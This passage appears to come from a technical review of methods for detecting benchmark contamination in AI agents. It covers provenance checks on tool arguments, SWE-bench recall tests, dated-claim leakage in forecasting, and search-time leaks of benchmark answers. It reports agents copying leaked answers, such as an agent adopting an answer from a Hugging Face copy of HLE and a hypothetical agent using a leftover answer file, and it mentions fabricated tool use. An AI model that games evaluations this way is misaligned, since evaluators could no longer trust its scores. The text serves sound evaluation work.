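The 77.4% figure is a warning for contamination checks but not an estimate of their accuracy, because PACT has to choose between sources with different levels of trust, whereas a contamination check only has to establish whether a legitimate source exists. PACT also gives uncertain cases a cautious label. This suits a security tool, but in a contamination check it would group memorised values with ordinary web text. PACT's rule for combined values is easier to reuse. A combined value keeps all the sources of its parts and takes the lowest trust level among them. Under this rule, a refund that an agent calculates from an unexplained price is also unexplained.

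The closest published rule to the definition of an unexplained value comes from She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, blocks actions that depart from what the user asked for. Part of its test for a tool call is

∀(p, v) ∈ a : ∃ e ∈ E(q, h) : DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

Here a is the set of arguments in the call, p is an argument's name and v is its value. E(q, h) is the evidence in the user's request q and the history h of earlier calls and results. Every value must follow from some piece of that evidence but need not be an exact copy. For example, a payment of $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850. The rule does not apply to arguments that the agent is expected to compose, such as the body of an email.

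Both a memorised order number and an invented one would fail this test. ProvenanceGuard blocks the call in either case, so it does not need to distinguish them. It also skips tools that only read data, on the grounds that they do little harm. A contamination check has to include those tools. In the second kettle run, the unexplained order number first appears in a read-only query, and by the time the agent calls the return tool, the number has a source.

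ProvenanceGuard uses language models to decide which arguments need evidence and whether the evidence is sufficient. Averaged over 11 models, it missed 2.1% of misaligned runs on one benchmark and 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, it also intervened in 13.0% of the runs with no wrong action by the benchmark's standard. These rates cover wrong tools and ambiguous requests as well as unsupported values, so they do not measure how well the rule would detect contamination.

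*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the agent report the source of each value. Its software adds instructions to the system prompt and required fields to every tool. In these fields, the agent must name the source of each argument and label the value as verbatim, derived or generated. An agent's account of its own knowledge is poor evidence of contamination, and the extra instructions may change how the agent works. But a program can check each claim. If the agent reports that it copied W5518204 from Lena's message, the program can search the message for that value.

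An evaluator who builds a matching program will have trouble finding a standard answer set to test it against. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets related to evidence in agent runs and found that none evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

### Memorised databases in text-to-SQL benchmarks

Research on text-to-SQL gives some idea of what models remember about databases. A text-to-SQL benchmark gives the model a question and a description of a database, and the model must write a SQL query that answers the question. Spider is the standard example, and its databases are available as SQL dumps, which are files of commands that rebuild a database. The commands name the tables and columns and insert a limited number of rows, so a model trained on these files could have learned the structure of the databases and some of their contents.

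*Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT models' performance on Spider with that on Termite, a new dataset the researchers created so that no model would have seen it. According to *SPENCE* (2026), GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, and its performance also fell when the researchers altered the databases using adversarial table disconnection. Both results suggest that memory contributed to the Spider scores. The lower performance on Termite could also mean that Termite is harder, although the researchers modeled it on Spider.

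Older evidence points the other way. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) reports that models prompted with exact fragments of a Spider file, which was publicly available on GitHub, did not continue it correctly. For example, they named table aliases differently from the gold queries. This is evidence against word-for-word recall in the models of that time, but it is weaker evidence about single facts, because a model may know that a table contains a certain column without being able to recite the file.

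*SPENCE* paraphrases benchmark questions using different sentence structures and compares a model's accuracy on the paraphrases with its accuracy on the originals. It uses four benchmarks released between 2018 and 2023. If a model relies on recognising the original questions, rewording them should lower its score. Like the comparison with Termite, this method assesses a whole dataset and does not detect premature use of a particular name or value.

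When an agent has to discover a database's structure for itself, its trace can reveal that it used a name it had not yet seen. BekchiAI gives its SQL agent one tool that lists the tables, one that shows the schema (the names of the tables and their columns), and one that runs queries. If the agent queries a table before calling either of the first two tools, and the prompt does not mention the table, then nothing earlier in the trace gave the agent that name.

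Such a flag often means little, because schema names follow conventions. A model that has never seen the shop's database could easily guess that it has a table called `orders` with a column called `customer_id`. It is much less likely to guess a table called `ord_hdr_v3`. The same applies to stored values. Suppose the shop records delivered orders under the code DLV2, and the agent's first query is:

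```
SELECT order_number FROM ord_hdr_v3 WHERE status = 'DLV2'
```

The table name and the code in the WHERE clause are both unexplained, and neither follows from ordinary English or common database practice. An evaluator can measure how guessable such names are by giving several models the task description without the schema and recording the names they try.

### Logs that differ from what the agent received

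The program compares each call with logged text, which may differ from what the agent saw, often because the log is truncated. If the log keeps only the beginning of a long result, any value from the missing part will look unexplained. Ma and colleagues prepared a shortened history that kept only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each result. Of the 1,639 correct values in ComplexFuncBench, 279 (17%) appeared in the full history but not in the shortened one. One was a hire car's ID, which began at character 2,946 of an 8,560-character result.

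The opposite error is harder to notice. If the agent's software shortens a result before passing it to the model but the log contains the whole result, the program will assume the agent received text it never saw, and may miss a memorised value. Other software shortens results only after the agent has seen them. Ma and colleagues note that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has a component that shortens tool outputs of more than 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. Allowed knowledge includes anything the agent received earlier, but an evaluator who wants a stricter check can search only the text that was still in the model's input at that step. Both checks require a log of the exact input at every step.

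If an agent sends a customer look-up and an order query in the same message, it writes the query before seeing the look-up's result. But if the look-up finishes first, a log sorted by time may show its result above the query. The program would then wrongly accept that result as the source of the order number in the query. Grouping calls by message prevents this error. The standard τ-bench agent makes only one call per turn, but many other agents make several.

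Some agents delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own input and tool calls. The program needs a separate store of known text for each agent, starting with the instructions that the agent received. With a shared store, the program would treat a value that one agent had found as known to another agent that had never received it. The program should add a sub-agent's report to the main agent's store, but it must also check the sub-agent's trace. If a sub-agent remembers Lena's order number and includes it in its report, the report accounts for the main agent's use of the number, and the unexplained first use appears only in the sub-agent's trace.

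Memory that carries over between runs can also supply hidden facts. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) gave an agent notes from 910 earlier sessions while it worked on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. In 86 tasks, the five most relevant notes included another customer's record. The agent's total reward was between 97 and 99 in all four versions of the experiment, including one with no memory, so the score couldn't be used to tell what the agent had received. The program should add retrieved notes to the store and label them as notes. If the notes are missing from the store, a value from an earlier session looks like something the model learned in training.

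Scripts can hide values from the program. An agent may write a script at one step and run it at the next, so the order number first appears in the call that creates the file. The program therefore has to parse the file's contents as well as the command that runs it. It will still miss a number that the script assembles from pieces, such as "W55" and "18204". A script can also use a loop to try every order number from W5518000 to W5518999. The script contains no complete order number, but one tool call produces 1,000 guesses, and an evaluator who counted tool calls would set q at 1. The database's own log gives the right count. The log also records legitimate lookups that the trace doesn't show, as when a script looks up Lena's order number and uses it immediately without printing it.

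An agent may write text that looks like a tool result although no tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which studies fabricated tool use, recommends logging the calls that the software actually executed and the results it returned. A program that checks an agent's calls against earlier results should take those results only from this log.

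## Checking search queries and code edits for facts not yet found

Exact matching works well for the kettle task's invented order numbers, but it is weaker when a benchmark uses public facts or code, which a model may know from ordinary web pages. When an agent uses a name that has not appeared earlier in the trace, the evaluator has to consider where the name came from and how likely a model would be to produce it without having seen the benchmark.

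### The origin of a search query

Take an invented question: "A novelist who trained as a vet set her second book in a town whose footbridge collapsed in the 1960s. Who designed the bridge?" The agent is supposed to find the novelist (Ines Corrall), then the book, the town and finally the engineer (Petra Vance). Its queries could have several origins:

| Query | Where its key information came from | What it suggests |
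|---|---|---|
| "novelist who trained as a vet" | The question | Nothing unusual |
| "Ines Corrall second novel", after a result has named her | An earlier result | Nothing unusual |
| "Tom Hadley novelist vet", when Hadley is the wrong person | The model | A guess that failed |
| "Ines Corrall second novel", as the first query | The model | The model knows of the novelist or guessed well |
| "Petra Vance footbridge", as the first query | The model | The model may already know the answer |

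The last query is the most suspicious because it skips the novelist, the book and the town. The model may still have worked through those links from general knowledge before it searched. That explanation is plausible if the model mentions Corrall and the town in its visible reasoning before it gets to Vance. If Vance's name appears with nothing leading up to it, the model is more likely to have seen the question with its answer.

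In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu sorted real agents' queries by where their key information first appeared. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the BrowseComp benchmark with a fixed library of documents. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that take long browsing to answer. The researchers called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result.

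More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds of a run. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a news article about the study, gives the later share as 70% to 80%, based on the paper's chart.

This share is not a contamination rate, because model-originated queries include wrong guesses. The researchers found that after a failed search, agents often just reworded the previous query. The rise in later rounds also suggests guessing, since an agent that remembered the answer would tend to finish early. A contamination check should count only model-originated queries that contain a correct hidden fact and, as with order numbers, account for how many wrong guesses came first.

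The evaluator also needs to know the hidden facts for each question. When the researchers later built their own benchmark, they had each question writer record the pages that led from the question to the answer. With such a record, the evaluator knows which names to look for and in what order an agent should find them.

A retrieval-originated query does not prove that the agent relied on its search results. When agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, the supporting evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds in 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of cases.

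### Removing the tools or the evidence

A closed-book test shows how much a model can answer from memory. The researchers removed all tools from six models and gave them questions from four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the expert-level exam HLE, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Each model made four attempts at every question, and its pass@4 score was the share of questions it answered correctly at least once.

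Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools, and access to tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them. These scores are higher than a single run would give because the models had four attempts at each question. For example, a model with an independent 14% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would score about 45%. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain.

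The researchers then let agents search BrowseComp-Plus after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or looked relevant without being helpful. All six models in this test did worse than they had with no tools at all:

| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Stripped index (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
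| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers conclude that agents use search mostly to confirm their own guesses, and that unhelpful documents lead them to abandon correct ones. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to an answer, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt might have discarded a correct answer because it could not confirm it.

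If a model answers correctly with a stripped index, it probably used memory or guessed, since no document supported the answer. A wrong answer is weak evidence of what the model knows, and an evaluator who relied on the stripped index would miss most of the questions MiniMax M2.5 could answer without tools.

### Ordinary knowledge and contamination

None of these percentages measures contamination, because a model can answer a closed-book question by training on the benchmark's files, by training on other text about the subject, or by guessing. The researchers call the pattern they found "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and distinguish it from contamination, since a model with broad knowledge can answer questions that weren't in its training data.

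They also built a new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, designed so that models would not already know the answers. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model they tested answered fewer than 2% of the questions. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the much higher closed-book scores on BrowseComp, unless BrowseComp's answers are easier to guess.

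With tools, eleven models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, averaged over four attempts, and 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its results the drop ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the drop.

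The comparison cannot distinguish contamination from ordinary knowledge, because using recent facts rules out both. An evaluator could distinguish them by writing new, unpublished questions about facts as old and as obscure as those in BrowseComp. Ordinary knowledge should help equally with both sets, so a higher closed-book score on the published questions would suggest that the model had seen them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, also uses recent facts and replaces its questions over time. Such benchmarks help prevent contamination, but they cannot measure it in older benchmarks.

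Run length can help an evaluator choose which traces to read. Agents finished many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, but rarely did so on LiveBrowseComp. A correct answer after one or two searches deserves a closer look, although an agent with good general knowledge will also finish quickly.

### Going straight to the faulty file

SWE-bench gives a coding agent a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request, and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The agent passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Software engineers reviewed these tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. The gold solution is the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch. The patch and later versions of the code that include it are public.

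An agent that opens the faulty file at once may remember the fix, but it may also have good reasons to look there. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a task from Django, a popular web framework. The issue reported that Django overwrote a method called `get_FOO_display` when users defined their own version. The agent listed the project's files, searched for similar names in the folder `django/db/models/`, and found the faulty file immediately. The wording of the issue and general familiarity with Django are enough to explain this.

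In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured how often a model can name the faulty file without seeing any code. They gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text and asked for one file path. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed by the gold patch. Because about a quarter of the issues in SWE-bench Verified revealed the path, they also calculated a separate score for issues that contained no file path or import statement.

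In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changed and asked eight models to write them again, given the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. They then calculated the share of five-token sequences in each model's answer that also occurred in the fixed code (a token is a word or part of a word). For each test, the table gives the results of the model that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, which was OpenAI's o3 for file paths and Claude 4 Opus for functions.

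| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Correct path, all issues (o3) | Correct path, no path in issue (o3) | Overlap with fixed code (Claude 4 Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench, random sample | 200 | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |
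| RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks | 39 | 43% | 42% | 18.1% |
| SWE-bench C#, an internal benchmark | 75 | 30% | 18% | 16.4% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the score differences within the same projects to models remembering particular tasks, and the lower scores on other projects to models being familiar with the projects in SWE-bench. Both explanations are plausible, but the sets also differ in other ways that could affect scores. Reviewers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the faulty file easier to infer. Newer issues may involve files that did not exist when the model was trained. RefactorBench's instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

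The comparison sets also show that one correct file path is weak evidence of contamination. On newer issues that mentioned no path, o3 still named the right file half the time, so a model that has memorised the task is only about twice as likely to open the right file first as one that hasn't. Opening the right file first across many tasks would be stronger evidence, provided the evaluator had a suitable comparison set.

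Chen and colleagues tested how much agents depend on familiar code. They rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rephrased the code near the bug, without changing what the program did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. With all these changes, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 72.8% to 66.8%. Both models spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the code. In the `get_FOO_display` task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix.

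Renaming alone lowered the pass rates of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewriting only the issue lowered them by at most 2.0 points. The agents therefore seem to rely more on knowing the project than on recognising the issue's wording. A human developer who knew Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, so the drop alone is not evidence of contamination.

As a control, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The pass rate stayed at 17.27%, which suggests that the changes had not simply made the tasks harder. But that rate is only 19 passes, so a drop of the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer passes, a difference that chance could easily hide.

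### Names and comments that the issue never mentions

What an agent writes in an edit can be stronger evidence than which file it edits. An evaluator can list the function names, parameters, error messages and comments the agent adds, then remove any that appear in the issue, the files the agent opened or the output of its commands. Any remaining items that match the gold patch are unexplained values. Some will be obvious choices, such as a variable called `result`, so the evaluator should test how guessable they are, as with table names.

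OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tasks that suit this check because their tests are flawed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation detail and rejected other correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent can pass only by choosing that exact name. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of the name unaided, so a pass is a reason to read the trace but doesn't prove that the model remembered the name.

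GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might be older. This evidently reflects knowledge of a later version of Django, which the model could have learned from Django's public release notes without ever seeing SWE-bench.

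OpenAI also questioned models directly about the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had it try for 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, but it published examples and not rates. The examples vary in strength:

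- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence saying that a login method should not query the database when the username is `None`. It named the right file and method and added the condition `if username is None or password is None`. The hint suggests the first half of that condition but not the second.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task ID and a short description of the change. It quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the project before the fix. The model could have learned them from the old code, which an agent working on the task is allowed to read.
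- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It gave the subject of the issue, the corrected text pattern and the line numbers in the patch. Nothing in the prompt could have supplied these details.

When evaluators find a match with the gold patch, they should therefore check whether the matching text is new. Liang and colleagues similarly measured whether the functions that models rewrote were closer to the fixed code or the faulty code. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' functions were closer to the fixed code by a few percentage points. On the mostly newer issues, all but two models wrote functions closer to the faulty code.

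Two further experiments tested recall on SWE-bench Verified without a comparison set. In one, Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. The lowest-scoring model, o3-mini, exactly reproduced at least one changed section in 11.7% of tasks, and the highest, Claude 4 Opus, did so in 31.6%. Some changes are only a line long, so a model could produce a few of them by chance.

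Chen and colleagues revealed each issue piece by piece and had experts look for details that the prompt had not yet included. They report clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The 65% figure appears to include cases where a model named only the affected file or function, which models can often do for unfamiliar issues, so recall of the patch or tests is better evidence of leakage.

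An agent may also find the fix during the run, for example in the project's git history, so the evaluator needs to rule this out before attributing a match to memory. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall in the newer SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

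### Dated claims in forecasting tests

A forecasting benchmark can backtest a model by asking it to predict past events as if from an earlier date. The model must ignore everything that became known after that date, so the evaluator can check when each fact in its reasoning could first have been known.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, turn this question into a procedure. They split a model's rationale into claims, each of which makes one checkable statement. For a claim c, τ(c) is the earliest date on which the public could have known c or worked it out. If the question's date is t, the claim is leaked when

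τ(c) > t

The procedure assigns each claim to one of nine types. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of justices on the US Supreme Court, count as safe. The outcome itself and its consequences always count as leaked. The other five types (conditions at a particular time, measurements, comparisons, events and publications) need a date. A language model first judges whether the date given in the rationale is plausible. If the date is implausible or missing, the system searches the web for the earliest reliable source. It treats a vague date as the end of the period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

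One question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a question date of 1 September 2018. The model's rationale contained seven claims. Three described events in August, before the question date. Three more concerned a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August, but a search showed that the settlement came on 29 September. The last claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which revealed the answer. An evaluator who trusted the model's dates would have missed three of the four leaked claims.

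In the example, the classifier labelled the three August events as timeless definitions, although the scheme has a separate type for events. This did no harm because the events happened before the question date. But the system does not search for the dates of timeless claims, so it would have passed a later event with the same label as safe.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much each claim affects the forecast. They rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and calculate each claim's Shapley value φ, which is its average effect on the forecast over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage score is

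Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is leaked and 0 otherwise. The Musk rationale scored 0.462, so leaked claims accounted for nearly half of the total influence. These weights are harder to interpret if the model remembers the outcome, because it may make the same forecast whichever claims it receives.

To check the procedure, Zhang and colleagues used 1,942 questions that three models could have learned the answers to in training and 827 whose outcomes came after all three models' training data ended. They told the models to use only information from before the question date and gave them no search tool. Average leakage scores were several times higher on the older questions:

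| Model | Answer could be in training data | Answer too recent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The procedure seems to flag clean reasoning rarely, since scores on recent questions were low. Zhang and colleagues attribute these low scores to invented claims that happened to carry later dates. The two groups of questions came from different collections, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in scores between the columns. When the models could search with a date filter, scores on recent questions rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%, because the filter let through later information.

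Leaked claims are harder to find when they sound general. Qwen3.5-35B had to rank five healthcare shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019. It ranked them perfectly, but five of its nine claims were leaked, including one about Moderna's work on a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020. A round of self-correction removed the explicit references to the pandemic, and the ranking remained almost perfect. However, its answer still included a Moderna share price of about $100 from January 2020 and a "vaccine development catalyst" from March.

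The same test can help define what an agent may know in coding tasks. An evaluator could allow anything a developer might have known about Django when the code given to the agent was written, and forbid anything from later versions. The `edit_only` parameter would then count as a leaked fact even if GPT-5.2 had never seen SWE-bench. This rule is stricter than forbidding only the benchmark's own files, but it fits the purpose of the task because later versions of Django contain the fix.

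Dates are less useful for comparing average scores. Evaluators often compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that four leading models failed this check even when every outcome came after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, so their forecasts can get worse for later events even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend either looking for a change right at a known cutoff, or using a matched set of clean questions to estimate leakage across the whole benchmark. The same objection applies to o3's lower accuracy on newer SWE-bench issues, since the model may know less about recent code.

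## Finding answers that leaked in during the run

If a suspicious value has no source in the trace, the model may have remembered it. If it does have a source, the evaluator has to check whether the agent was supposed to have access to that source, because the matching program does not.

Suppose the shop's agent can also open files. It looks Lena up, lists the files in its working folder and opens `expected_actions.json`, which a developer left there after a test. The file contains the order number, the item ID and the card ID, and the agent copies all three into a correct return call. Each value has an earlier source, so the program reports nothing.

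### Tracing an answer back to its source

To find leaks of this kind, the evaluator has to check the correct values, including those that the program has already accepted:

1. Search everything the agent received for each hidden fact and for the final answer, and find where each first appears.
2. Classify the source and decide whether the task intended the agent to read it.
3. Compare what the agent was doing before and after it read the source.
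4. Close the source, and search the other traces for it.
5. Rerun the task and check the new trace in the same way.

The first appearance of an answer in the trace matters because an agent may look for confirmation after finding a leaked answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent came across the gold answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, or on the paper archive arXiv. One task asked for the closest eatery to a state park in Connecticut that was still open at 11pm on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a dataset page that contained the question and its answer, McDonald's. It noted that the dataset seemed to be a benchmark for AI systems, then searched for the opening hours of the McDonald's near the park. An evaluator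 who looked only at the last source before the answer might find a restaurant listing and see nothing wrong, but the agent searched for McDonald's because of the leak.

The third step is needed because an agent can find an answer without using it. In another of the eight cases, GPT-4.1 found the answer in an arXiv summary, decided not to use it and carried on with the task.

The source's location determines how to close it:

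| Where the answer first appears | Example | How to close the source |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | A copy of the benchmark with its answers | Block the page or the whole site |
| The task's files | A later fix in a project's history | Delete it and rebuild the environment |
| The agent's prompt | A test task among the worked examples | Replace the examples |

Whether a source is legitimate depends on the task. CAISI defines solution contamination as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting the task imitates. In the footbridge question, the agent should find a newspaper article that names Petra Vance as the engineer, but a dataset page that lists the question next to her name is a leak, because nobody with a real question about a bridge would have such a page.

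### Copies of benchmarks on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem "search-time contamination" in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when an agent's web search returns clues to an answer from material derived from the benchmark itself. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and counted a run as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

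| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) |
| GPQA, four attempts per question | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

The paper summarises these rates as about 3% of questions, which fits HLE but not SimpleQA. Pooling all the runs gives 2.1%.

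On HLE, the agents scored higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, contaminated runs had been no more accurate than the others, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on those questions, an effect that didn't show up when comparing contaminated and clean questions.

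If 3.4% of questions leak and the leak raises accuracy on them by 15 points, the benchmark score rises by only about half a point. That could still reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

The address check can flag harmless pages and miss leaked answers. For HLE, it flags any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". It does not check whether the page contained the question the agent was working on. It also misses all copies of the benchmark on other sites, which Han and colleagues consider its main limitation.

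To look for other sources, they limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search, so pages published after the release seem to have helped the agents. Some of those pages may have copied or discussed the questions, but others may have been ordinary new pages about the same subjects. Perplexity's date filter relies on each page's recorded date, so it can let later pages through when that date is missing.

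The contamination rates depend on the search tool as well as the benchmark. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that some of these agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A better search tool could therefore raise the contamination rate even if the model stayed the same.

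Benchmark developers have two common defences, and third parties had undone both. Users must request access to HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, but people with access had uploaded open copies. Some datasets also include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets model developers find the dataset and exclude it from training, but some of the people who copied HLE and GPQA had removed it.

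### Three levels of leakage

A page from a benchmark's website may contain the answer, only the question, or neither. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate these cases and use a different detector for each:

- Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when a search returns an address that points to benchmark material. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns, such as dataset names and exam-preparation sites.
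- Question-context leakage occurs when the agent retrieves the question's wording or the passage behind it, without the answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage occurs when the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this. It must find long verbatim stretches of the question paired with the answer, and it must reject similar questions with different details.

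The third rule keeps ordinary research out of the count. Working out the answer from a clinical guideline is legitimate, even if the guideline makes the question easy. The second level is harder to judge. Finding the question's source article may be an unfair shortcut on a reasoning benchmark, but it may be the whole task on a browsing benchmark.

The researchers checked the third detector by hand. On the first 160 questions of the Medbullets benchmark, it found 83.3% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, about 95% of its flags were correct, but they did not look for leaks it missed.

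The main experiment ran one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on 6,803 medical questions from six benchmarks. The last two columns of the table below give the share of correct predictions at the turn when the answer leaked and at the next turn.

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address | Answer leaked | Correct at the leak | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
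| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

Suspicious addresses were far more common than leaked answers, partly because the address patterns are broad. They include all of GitHub and words such as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test might match. An evaluator can use the address check to choose pages to read, but should not report its hits as contamination.

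Some of the large jump after a leak comes from agents that had not yet offered an answer, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn with no prediction as wrong. Those agents might have reached the right answer without the leak. A trace is more convincing if the agent had already settled on a different answer. In one such case, shown by Han and colleagues, Sonar Deep Research compared its own wrong answer with the one in a Hugging Face copy of HLE and submitted the copy's answer.

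Reading the question online also made the agent more likely to read the answer soon afterward. On four of the five benchmarks with enough data to test this, the rate of answer leaks in later turns was 2.5 to 6.7 times as high once the agent had found the question's text. An evaluator who finds the question's wording in a search result should read the steps after it closely.

### How much leaked answers raise the score

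Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from the HLE subset, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions with no suspicious address. But the detector found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have raised the score by at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from undetected leaks or from a difference in difficulty between questions with and without a suspicious address. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions with no suspicious address than it did overall.

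The effect is easier to see on MedMCQA because so many of its answers leaked. The agent was right on about 95% of the 507 questions with a leaked answer and about 85% of the others. Leaving out the 507 questions would lower its score by 2 to 3 points. Attributing that difference to the leaks still assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard.

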